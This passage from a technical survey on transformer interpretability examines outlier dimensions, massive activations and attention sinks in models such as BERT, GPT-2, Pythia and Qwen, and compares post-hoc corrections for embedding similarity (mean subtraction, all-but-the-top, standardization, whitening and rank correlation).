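These thresholds are not fixed. Kovaleva and colleagues used two standard deviations for RoBERTa and a third of the layers for BERT-large. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) added a requirement that removing the coordinate must do at least five times more damage to the model's accuracy. That requirement makes it partly true by definition that outlier dimensions are important to the model.

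Chen and colleagues found that 20 of 24 recent model checkpoints pass the test for massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails because its peak of 7,968 is only 573 times the median at the same token, below the required 1,000. The printed figures for two passing checkpoints, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, also give ratios below 1,000 (59 and 742), so the count may be slightly too high. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, avoid fixed thresholds because small models show the same pattern at lower values.

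A massive activation does not necessarily create a rogue dimension in the cosine sense, because so few tokens have it, but it can still dominate the variance. A coordinate that is 10,000 at the first token of every 1,000-token text and 0 everywhere else accounts for 96% of the total variance if the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1.

One coordinate can also fit several descriptions. *Embracing Anisotropy* reports the values of coordinate 334 in Gemma-2-2B-it for a biology question, averaged over the layers. The coordinate was 2,048 at the marker that starts the text, 324 at the next word, and between 130 and 147 at words such as "biology" and "Krebs".

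### Disabling a handful of coordinates

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether models need their outlier coordinates by setting the normalization weight and bias of those coordinates to 0 in every layer, which makes the coordinates 0 in every layer's output. In a 12-layer model this changes only 24 numbers per coordinate. They hid 15% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and measured the model's loss on them, which is the average negative log probability it gives the correct token.

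| Model | Outlier coordinates | Loss of the intact model | Without as many random coordinates | Without the most damaging outlier | Without all outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

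At a loss of 2.30, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 10%, and at a loss of 4.53, about 1%. Without its two outlier dimensions, RoBERTa even replaced words that the researchers had left visible with unrelated ones.

Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on standard language tasks and then removed its two outlier coordinates. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned models and saw a similar fall, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random coordinates had no measurable effect in either study.

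By contrast, when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the two coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points. So the tasks do not require these coordinates. BERT's other weights depend on them after pre-training, but fine-tuning can adjust the model to work with the remaining 766.

Removing outlier coordinates also raises the loss of other architectures. Removing two raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Removing one from GPT-2 Large raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six multiplied its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by more than 300.

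*Embracing Anisotropy* set one coordinate at a time to 0 in every layer of the more recent Qwen3-8B and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, about what guessing among four answers would give. The study chose these coordinates on the same questions it used to measure the damage, which exaggerates the effect but could not by itself produce a 51-point fall.

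### Why removal near the output does less

Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments largely explain why Timkey and van Schijndel, who changed only the last four layers, saw so little damage. Removing both outlier dimensions from BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model. Removing them from the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and removing them from all 12 raised it to 4.53. The damage grew as they included earlier layers, because each layer then received a vector that the previous layers had already distorted.

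The two studies also changed different weights in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel changed the normalization weights. In GPT-2, this hides a coordinate from the next part of the model, but the residual stream still carries it forward. Kovaleva and colleagues set to 0 the feedforward weights that write the coordinate into the stream.

The measures also differ. Timkey and van Schijndel compared each coordinate's share of the cosine with its share of the total change in predictions. If a coordinate supplied 90% of the cosine and 5% of the change in predictions, the mismatch would be large, but the coordinate could still be important to the model because 5% is nearly 40 times the average coordinate's share.

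Some of the damage from full removal may come from the change in the vector's scale rather than from lost information. For example, a vector with 767 coordinates of variance 1 and one coordinate of 28 has a standard deviation of about 1.42. Without the large coordinate, the standard deviation is about 1, so the next normalization makes every other coordinate about 42% larger than in the unmodified model. Setting the large coordinate to its average value would have kept the scale roughly intact and isolated the effect of that coordinate's variation.

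### What the outlier dimensions do in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues linked BERT's two outlier dimensions to a pattern in attention. An attention head gives each token a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from every other token. In many BERT heads, most tokens put most of their weight on the same few tokens, often punctuation or the special markers at the start and end of the text. When the researchers removed the outlier dimensions, this pattern disappeared from the tenth layer of the example they plotted.

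Puccetti and colleagues found, across 1,500 text sequences, that in most layers tokens with large values in the outlier coordinates also tended to receive attention from most other tokens. The relation was negative in some of the first and last layers. For ten random coordinates, the correlation was about 0. They hypothesize that BERT fails without its outlier coordinates because it can no longer focus on the special tokens.

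With the coordinates removed, BERT also predicted frequent words more often and rare words less often than the intact model did, across 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. This could be a direct effect of the coordinates, or damaged models may predict common words more often in general.

Outlier dimensions can also carry task-specific information. In 2023 Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff reported that outlier dimensions from pre-training persist after fine-tuning, and that the value of a single one can be enough to perform the task with little loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that removing them before fine-tuning does little harm, because fine-tuning can encode the task decision in a high-variance coordinate when that is convenient and use other coordinates if that one is missing.

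*Embracing Anisotropy* found that some coordinates respond to content without fine-tuning for a task. In Gemma-2-2B-it, coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and mathematical symbols, and coordinate 2106 to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". The study selected coordinates by their average size in texts on one subject, so it was likely to find some that respond to that subject. The examples still show that a large coordinate can vary with meaning, which is a reason not to treat all large coordinates as noise.

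### Massive activations as a bias in attention

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations, by contrast, keep nearly the same value for different inputs. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. Setting the largest few to 0 makes the model's performance collapse.

The outlier coordinates work together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large part of the attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant. If it gives the first token a score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0, the first token receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94% of the weight. The head then adds almost the same vector at every position, like a constant bias.

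A massive activation makes the first token easy to find. Chen and colleagues report a value of 17,664 in a Qwen3-8B vector whose median absolute value is 3.14. If no other coordinate of that vector is large, normalization before attention turns 17,664 into about 64 and a typical coordinate into about 0.01, ignoring the learned weights. Attention therefore receives nearly the same input for the first token in every text.

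Sun and colleagues tested this account by adding explicit bias parameters to attention in small GPT-2 models, and massive activations did not form. Massive activations had apparently substituted for the missing parameters. They can also occur separately from attention sinks. McClendon and colleagues describe a change to the training of attention that suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites a modified attention formula that suppresses the sinks but leaves massive activations in place.

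### A test with a protected output channel

Vemula's own experiment, published in June 2026, tested a different explanation, that massive activations might keep something stable in the residual stream, which every layer changes. The model uses the residual stream both as working memory and as the vector from which it reads its answer. If the explanation is right, a model with a separate place for its answer should not need massive activations.

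Vemula therefore split the residual stream in two. Layers can add to and erase from a scratch stream but can only add to the protected stream, from which the model computes its final prediction. He trained standard and two-stream models with 160 million and 290 million parameters on the same web text, and at each size the two reached about the same loss. He also trained a standard model that normalizes the queries and keys in attention, because earlier work had found that this reduces outliers.

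For each stream, Vemula divided the average absolute value of the largest coordinate by the median over all coordinates. He also divided the size of the most prominent coordinate at the first token by its size over all tokens, so a value of 1 means the coordinate is not concentrated on the first token. The table gives his results for the larger models.

| Stream from a 290-million-parameter model | Largest coordinate relative to median | Concentration on first token |
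|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, with a penalty that discourages writing | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream developed its own outlier coordinate, and the penalty concentrated it more on the first token. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the feature wherever they read their answer from, which suggests that it has a function.

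A simpler possibility is that the protected stream just inherited the outlier from the scratch stream. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts as an exact copy, and the outlier appeared in coordinate 22 of both. The experiment also did not remove the rebuilt outlier to see whether the model needed it.

It is also unclear whether these outliers are massive activations. The standard model's largest coordinate was no stronger at the first token than elsewhere, and the ratios of 7 to 28 are far below the 1,000 that Sun and colleagues require, although Vemula averaged over tokens and Sun and colleagues did not. The model with normalized queries and keys had almost no concentration on the first token and reached about the same loss, which is evidence that a model of this size does not need that concentration. The experiment does show that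 a separate output stream does not by itself prevent outlier coordinates.

### Likelihood training and the common offset

Several explanations of anisotropy start with the way a model learns its vocabulary. To predict a token, it computes a vector h from the context and gives each token i the probability

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(w_i\cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot h)}$$

where w_i is the output vector of token i. If y is the correct token, a step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes each output vector by

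$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,(1[i=y]-p_i)\,h$$

The indicator 1[i = y] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The update moves the correct token's vector towards h and every other vector away from h. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first is correct and the step size is 1, their vectors change by 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h.

Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens into a narrow region. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all updates push its vector away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states share an offset, these pushes have a common direction. Biś and colleagues generalized the argument in 2021, arguing that at each step all output vectors except one move in the same direction, so over many steps the vocabulary's vectors acquire a common component.

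The formula limits this drift because the changes always add up to 0, as 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 does in the example. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean of all output vectors unchanged, but it can still separate frequent tokens from rare ones. Running text consists mostly of frequent tokens, so the mean over a text can be far from zero even if the mean over the vocabulary is close to zero.

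Language models are normally trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. In 2025 Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argued that this division is a cause of anisotropy. In the example, Adam's first step would move all three vectors by the same amount, the first towards h and the other two away from it, so the changes no longer cancel and the mean of the vocabulary vectors shifts. Rare tokens have small gradients, so the division enlarges their steps most.

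Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed a version of Adam that averages the gradient-size estimates over the vocabulary, which restores the cancellation. They reported better embeddings, and better model performance when the training dataset was large enough. Changing only this part of the optimizer changed the geometry, which is experimental evidence for Adam's role.

All three accounts explain a common offset in the vocabulary vectors. Many models use the same table for their output vectors and their layer 0 vectors, so this offset can enter the contextual embeddings. BERT shares its table in this way, but its average cosine is close to 0 in layer 0 and about 0.5 in layer 11, so most of the offset in its contextual embeddings must arise between those layers. The accounts also do not explain why a few coordinates carry so much of the offset.

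### Token frequency and the outlier dimensions

Puccetti and colleagues attribute the outlier coordinates to the uneven frequencies of tokens. In BERT and RoBERTa, a token's frequency in the training data correlated much more strongly with the size of its value in an outlier coordinate than in a random one. For one of BERT's outlier coordinates, the correlation was highest in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage. For the other, the correlation was highest in the early layers, but removing the coordinate damaged word prediction most in the late layers. So the correlation does not reliably indicate how much the model depends on a coordinate.

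To test whether token frequency is a cause of the outliers, they trained three versions of BERT-medium from the same starting weights. The first was trained on text with a separator token after every sentence. The second had a separator only after every 256 tokens, which cut the number of separators to about a tenth. The third had a separator after every sentence, but many occurrences of frequent words were replaced with random rare words to make the token distribution flatter.

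| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After removing the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, flatter word frequencies | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model fits the frequency explanation, because it developed no outlier whose removal did serious damage. But its training text was full of random words and it was a worse model, so Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that its weaker outliers may partly reflect poorer training. The second model fits the part of the explanation about separators poorly, because separators were much rarer in its training text, yet removing its outlier did more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more.

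Outside language models, Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a protein model or an audio model, which they attribute to the models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in an image transformer, whose accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 92.5% to 84.9% without them. Image patches do not come from a vocabulary with frequent and rare tokens, so token frequency in the ordinary sense cannot be the only cause of outlier dimensions.

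### Positional embeddings

BERT and RoBERTa add a learned position vector to each token's starting vector. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the outlier coordinates to these position vectors. BERT's first position vector has extreme values in two coordinates, one of which holds the smallest value in 96.6% of contextual embeddings. They propose that layer normalization, which uses the same weights for every token, spreads the extreme value to all positions, and that the residual stream then carries it to later layers.

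Researchers trained one RoBERTa model with position vectors and one without. In the normal model, a single coordinate held the largest value in 82.6% of the embeddings. The model without position vectors had no such outlier, but it hardly worked as a language model because it could not use word order. Its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. The outlier may be missing because the model never learned much.

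Kovaleva and colleagues set the relevant weights of BERT's starting vectors, including the position vectors, to 0 and found that the extreme values still appeared. This is evidence against a direct role for the input. Both findings can be true if the position vectors help determine which coordinate becomes extreme during training and the normalization weights then keep it extreme.

Position vectors cannot be a general explanation, because Llama and Qwen models develop massive activations without them. These models encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention. For BERT and RoBERTa, the explanation covers both the outlier coordinates and much of the common offset, since Luo and colleagues found that setting the outliers to 0 made the embeddings nearly isotropic by average cosine.

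### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

In 2024 Godey and colleagues argued that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. If rare tokens caused it, models with few rare tokens should be largely free of it, but the group found high average cosine similarity in character-level language models and in transformers for images and speech. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in an audio model, but both findings can hold, because vectors can share an offset without having a coordinate whose removal damages the model.

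There is a simple reason why attention could make use of a common offset. Attention scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors with a matrix M. Let the reading token's vector be μ + x and the vector of a token it might read from be μ + y, where μ is the common offset. The score is

$$(\mu+x)^{\top}M(\mu+y)=\mu^{\top}M\mu+x^{\top}M\mu+\mu^{\top}My+x^{\top}My$$

The first two terms are the same for every y, so they do not affect how the reading token divides its attention. The third term depends only on y and gives some tokens a fixed advantage no matter which token is reading. Puccetti and colleagues saw this pattern in BERT, and it also occurs with attention sinks. An offset is therefore useful to a model that needs such a pattern, although this does not prove that training will produce one.

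Also in 2024, Machina and Mercer reported that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and concluded that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers. They linked this isotropy to the final layer normalization.

Pythia models can have a strong shared offset and massive activations in their hidden layers and still produce isotropic vectors at the output. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found an average cosine of about 0.8 in Pythia's earlier layers, and McClendon and colleagues found extreme coordinates at the sink token in Pythia models of every size they measured, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The offset is very common in hidden layers, but a transformer can remove it when it isn't needed at the output.

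### Why the extreme values sit in single coordinates

The causes of a common offset don't explain why it often falls on one to three coordinates, since it could be spread over hundreds. The leading explanation is the optimizer. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision in 2023, and attributed the alignment with individual coordinates to the way Adam rescales each one separately.

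If the gradient in two coordinates is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it moves along (1, 1) instead. Rotating the axes so that one lies along the gradient turns the gradient into (5, 0), and Adam's first step then has the same direction as plain gradient descent. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent, so Adam can favour the model's own coordinates over other directions.

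A 2025 study by Park and colleagues supports this explanation. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park's team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimizer that has no preferred axes, and the usual outliers did not appear. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in finished models because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

Which coordinates become extreme seems to depend largely on chance. BERT-base has its outliers in coordinates 308 and 381, but a version other researchers trained from a different random start has them in 218 and 674. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in the random seed and found no overlap among the runs' three largest coordinates at the sink token. The coordinate numbers of outliers therefore do not carry over from one trained model to another.

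### How massive activations arise and grow

In a trained model, massive activations can appear within a single layer. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the first token through Qwen3-4B. Its vector was about as long as those of other tokens until layer 7, where it grew several hundredfold. The normalization before that layer's feedforward part has large weights in the coordinates where the first token already has large values, so it amplifies this token more than the others. The feedforward part then amplifies the result much further. Attention sinks appear in the next layer.

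After layer 7, the first token's vector keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different texts. This happens because later layers only add to the residual stream, and their additions are small compared with the vector already there.

Shi and colleagues found such a layer in models of several families, but Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that not every model has one. The largest values jumped in early or middle layers in Qwen2.5 and in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, but grew more gradually with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. The two studies may have tracked different tokens, because Chen and colleagues recorded the maximum over all tokens, while Shi and colleagues followed only the first token.

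McClendon and colleagues studied how these large values grow during training. A large value at the first token may be useful because it reduces the gradients that token receives in the backward pass, which computes how to change the model's weights. The first token receives gradients from the many later tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides these gradients by the overall scale of the token's vector, so a longer vector receives smaller gradients. When McClendon and colleagues disabled individual large coordinates in a model with 51 million parameters, the gradient at the first normalization it reached changed in inverse proportion to the vector's overall scale. The effect depended on that scale, not on any particular coordinate.

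Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, opposes this growth. Let w be the weights that write a coordinate into the residual stream, g their gradient and λ the strength of the decay. The length of w increases when

$$-\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}>\lambda$$

In Pythia-410M, the left side was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, far below the weight decay of 0.01, so the raw gradients were too small to maintain them. After Adam's rescaling, the left side was above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near 0 for random ones. Adam therefore helps maintain the outliers as well as placing them in single coordinates.

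McClendon and colleagues also trained the small model with different strengths of weight decay, λ. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so four times as much decay roughly halved it. When they turned decay off near the peak, the median activation kept rising, whereas with decay it fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. This last result concerns the scale of all the coordinates, because the massive activation itself levelled off at a constant learning rate.

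As training continues, fewer coordinates have extreme values. In Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length after 16,000 steps and 99% after 143,000. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why those three stayed large while others of similar size shrank.

Architecture affects the size of the peak too. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feedforward blocks. The peak was 35,328 in the ordinary Qwen3-32B and 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of nearly the same size. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the expert blocks cause the smaller peak.

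The accounts of Shi and colleagues and of McClendon and colleagues explain outlier coordinates at a few tokens. They also explain concentrated variance, because a few very long vectors can account for most of the variance in a layer. They do not explain an offset that ordinary tokens share.

### Frequency, curvature and concentrated variance

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of concentrated variance that does not need extreme values. They assume that, in a small neighbourhood, embeddings lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. Close to any point, the surface is almost flat, like a small patch of the Earth. For a curvature of 1, a vector that moves a distance t along the flat directions moves only about t²/2 away from the flat patch. At t = 0.1 this is 0.005, a twentieth of the movement along the patch.

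Token frequency matters because frequent tokens stay close to their central point. Bernas and colleagues compared each token's starting vector across many checkpoints after the warm-up phase of training. Frequent tokens moved less than rare ones in Pythia and SmolLM2, with a correlation of about −0.5, but the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1 in two sizes of EuroBERT. Since frequent tokens provide most of the training data and remain at small t, training exposes the model to little of the curvature.

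Training may then amplify the near-flatness of the data, concentrating the variance further in a few directions. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so directions in which the inputs vary more receive larger updates. On this account, the layer comes to depend more on these directions, which makes later updates along them larger as well.

Bernas and colleagues tested the prediction about gradients in ten models. For each layer, they used activations from early checkpoints to find the directions with the most variance, which they took as a stand-in for the flat directions. They compared the gradient in those directions with that in the same number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the gradient per direction was often at least ten times as strong in the high-variance directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M, for example, the ratio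 was 21 early in training and 2.3 late.

These ratios are weaker support than they appear to be. The measured gradients are products of an error signal and the activations, so they will usually be largest where the activations vary most, whatever causes the variation. The same result would appear if outlier coordinates or massive activations had produced the dominant directions. The test supports the claim that training reinforces directions that already have high variance, but it cannot show that frequency and curvature created those directions. A stronger test would flatten the token frequencies in training, as Puccetti and colleagues did, and measure whether the variance becomes less concentrated.

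## Mean subtraction, standardization, whitening and rank measures

Researchers who compare embeddings from a trained model can transform the vectors after extracting them. The model keeps its outlier coordinates, so these corrections avoid the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues caused by disabling those coordinates. Mean subtraction, all-but-the-top, standardization and whitening estimate statistics from a sample of embeddings and apply the same transformation to every vector. Rank correlation needs no sample because it replaces the formula used to compare two vectors.

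### The five procedures

Let x be an embedding with d coordinates, written as a row, and take a sample of N embeddings from the same layer of the same model. The sample's mean vector is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_n$$

Mean subtraction replaces x with x − μ. This removes the common offset and leaves the variance in every direction as it was.

All-but-the-top also removes the D directions in which the centred vectors vary most. If u₁, …, u_D are the first D principal components, the corrected vector is

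$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big((x-\mu)\cdot u_k\big)\,u_k$$

Mu and Viswanath recommend a D of about d/100, which is 3 for a 300-dimensional static vector and 7 or 8 for a 768-dimensional contextual one. In their tests on seven word-similarity benchmarks, the correlation with human ratings rose by an average of about 1 point (out of 100) for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe. Only one of the 14 scores fell, GloVe's on RG65.

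Unlike the formula above, their printed algorithm computes the sum from x instead of x − μ, which leaves every vector with the same offset along the removed directions. This can matter a great deal for contextual embeddings, because their outlier coordinates often have both a large mean and a large variance.

Standardization works on one coordinate at a time. It subtracts the coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation σᵢ:

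$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Every coordinate then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so none can hold more than 1/d of the total variance.

Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, not just along each coordinate. It starts from the covariance matrix C, finds its principal components (the columns of U) and their variances (the diagonal of Λ), and rescales the vector along each component:

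$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(x_n-\mu)^{\top}(x_n-\mu)=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad x'=(x-\mu)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

Whitening makes the covariance matrix the identity. For example, the covariance matrix from the first section has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. Both coordinates have a variance of 2.5, so standardization divides both by 1.58 and the cloud stays elongated. Whitening divides by 2 along (1, 1) and by 1 along (1, −1), which makes the cloud round.

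Rank correlation, also called Spearman's ρ, replaces each coordinate with its rank among the d coordinates of the same vector and then correlates the two lists of ranks. If rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks in the two vectors and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The vectors (1, 2, 20) and (−1, −2, 20) have a cosine of 0.98 because of their large shared third coordinate. Their ranks are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), which gives a Spearman's ρ of 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The third coordinate counts only as the highest rank, so increasing it further would not change ρ.

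| Correction | Common offset | Concentrated variance | Outlier coordinates | Same result after rotating the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Removed | Unchanged | Mean removed, variance unchanged | Yes |
| All-but-the-top | Removed | Removed in the top D directions | Removed if they are among those directions | Yes |
| Standardization | Removed | Reduced only where single coordinates cause it | Variance equal to that of the others | No |
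| Whitening | Removed | Removed | Variance equal to that of the others | Yes |
| Rank correlation | Removed only if it is equal in all coordinates | Mostly unchanged | Limited to an extreme rank | No |

Adding a constant to every coordinate of a vector doesn't change the ranks of the coordinates, so rank correlation removes the offset of the shifted sphere described earlier, in which every coordinate has a mean of 3. Two unrelated vectors from that cloud have a cosine of 0.9 but a rank correlation of about 0. If half of the coordinates have a mean of 3 and the other half a mean of −3, the offset is just as long and the cosine is still 0.9. But the same half of the coordinates then holds the high ranks in every vector, so the rank correlation of unrelated vectors is about 0.75. Rank correlation is therefore a poor way to remove an offset that is uneven over many coordinates, though it works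 well for limiting the influence of a few extreme ones.

### Different whitenings, same cosines

Whitening has more than one solution. *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) requires a matrix W for which WᵀCW is the identity, where C is the covariance matrix. If W meets this requirement, so does W followed by any rotation. With C = UΛUᵀ, a common variant called ZCA whitening uses W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which rotates the rescaled vector back towards the original axes.

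The choice has no effect on similarity scores. The requirement implies that WWᵀ = C⁻¹, so the dot product of two whitened vectors is

$$x'\cdot y'=(x-\mu)\,WW^{\top}(y-\mu)^{\top}=(x-\mu)\,C^{-1}(y-\mu)^{\top}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on W, so every full whitening of the same sample gives the same dot products, and therefore the same lengths, distances and cosines.

The choice of rotation matters in two cases. It changes the individual coordinates, so an analysis that ranks or inspects single coordinates after whitening can give different results for different versions of whitening. It also matters when a researcher whitens two sets separately, such as English and Arabic sentences, and then compares vectors across them, because each set may have a different rotation.

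### The 101-coordinate example, corrected

The example from the section on cosine similarity has 100 ordinary coordinates and one extra coordinate with a value of 30 or −30. The ordinary coordinates alone give related pairs a cosine of 0.5 and unrelated pairs a cosine of 0. The table shows what each correction does if the ordinary coordinates are normally distributed and uncorrelated. All-but-the-top removes one component in this example.

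| Correction | Constant +30: related | Constant +30: unrelated | Varying ±30: related, same sign | Varying ±30: related, opposite signs | Varying ±30: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.85 | ±0.90 |
| Mean subtraction | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.85 | ±0.90 |
| All-but-the-top | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Standardization or whitening | 0.50 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.485 | ±0.01 |
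| Rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.44 | ±0.03 |

Mean subtraction completely removes the effect of the extra coordinate when it is constant. When the coordinate varies between 30 and −30, its mean is already 0, so mean subtraction does nothing. Standardization turns ±30 into ±1, so the coordinate changes a dot product of about 50 by 1 in either direction, and the squared length is 101. If the coordinate is constant, its standard deviation is 0 and standardization would divide by 0, so the researcher has to drop the coordinate.

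Neither mean subtraction nor standardization fully corrects the intermediate case, where the extra coordinate is +30 for 95% of tokens and −30 for the other 5%. The mean is 27, so subtracting it leaves the common tokens at 3 and the rare ones at −57. Two unrelated common tokens then have a cosine of 0.08, close to the correct value of 0, but two unrelated rare tokens still have a cosine of 0.97. Standardization lowers the cosine for rare tokens to 0.16. With Mu and Viswanath's printed version of all-but-the-top, every token would end up at −27 in the extra coordinate, and unrelated pairs would have a cosine of 0.88.

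If a coordinate has one value for a small fraction p of tokens and another value for the rest, standardization gives the rare group a value of size √((1 − p)/p), regardless of how extreme the original was. For a massive activation at the first of every 1,000 tokens, this is about 32. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one such value gives two first tokens a cosine of about 0.20, and three give about 0.42, even if the words are unrelated. Leaving the first token out of both the sample and the comparison avoids the problem.

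### Human similarity ratings after correction

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether corrected similarities agree better with human judgment. They used four datasets in which people rated word pairs for similarity or relatedness: RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. The ratings are for words without context, so the researchers built one vector per word by averaging its embeddings over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Excluding words with too few sentences left 4,577 pairs covering 1,894 words. For each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, they computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, and averaged it over the four datasets.

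Standardization helped most, improving on the raw vectors in every layer except the early layers of BERT. In those layers, one coordinate already dominates the average cosine, but the order of the scores still depends on much of the vector. The improvement is good evidence that the problem comes from single coordinates, because standardization does not correct a dominant direction that is spread evenly over many coordinates.

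Mean subtraction alone helped substantially, except in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The outlier coordinates in those layers have exceptionally high variance, so one to three of them still determined the scores after centring, as in the varying case above. Subtracting the mean made these layers isotropic as measured by average cosine, but it did not make the similarities much more useful.

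All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, worked in most layers but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, where the correlation stayed about as poor as for the raw vectors. Removing only the first component worked better for RoBERTa, so some of the other six probably carried information about meaning. For the last layer of GPT-2, removing any number of components gave no significant improvement, which Timkey and van Schijndel do not explain. Perhaps the variances of the remaining coordinates were still very unequal, which standardization corrects but removing a few directions does not.

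Rank correlation improved the agreement in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or all-but-the-top. Its advantage is that it needs no corpus.

After correction, similarities in the late layers correlated with human ratings as well as those in the middle layers did, and sometimes better. Earlier work had found almost no correlation in the last layers of these models, and researchers took this to mean that late layers become specialized for the training task and lose general information about words. The late layers had kept that information, but a few coordinates had prevented cosine similarity from reflecting it.

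The test supports claims about general word meaning, not meaning in context, because averaging over sentences removes most of what is specific to each one. The average across datasets also gives RG65, with at most 65 pairs, the same weight as SimVerb-3500, so small differences between the corrections may be noise.

### Corrections for sentence embeddings

Applied work has used these corrections mostly on sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence with one vector. The usual test is semantic textual similarity, in which people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, typically from 0 to 5. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines of the sentence vectors, multiplied by 100. Averaged BERT vectors do surprisingly badly. On STS-B, a standard benchmark, they scored about 47, while averaged GloVe vectors scored 58.

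In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) attributed this to the shape of the space. They pointed to BERT's vocabulary vectors, whose average length rises from 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words to 1.45 for the rarest group they examined. Rare words are also further from their nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues argued that this leaves poorly defined "holes" in the space, and that averages of contextual embeddings can land in them.

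Their remedy, BERT-flow, is a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that computes an invertible function. Suppose the flow maps a sentence embedding u to z = g(u). BERT stays frozen, and training adjusts g to maximize

$$\log p(g(u))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(u)}{\partial u}\right|$$

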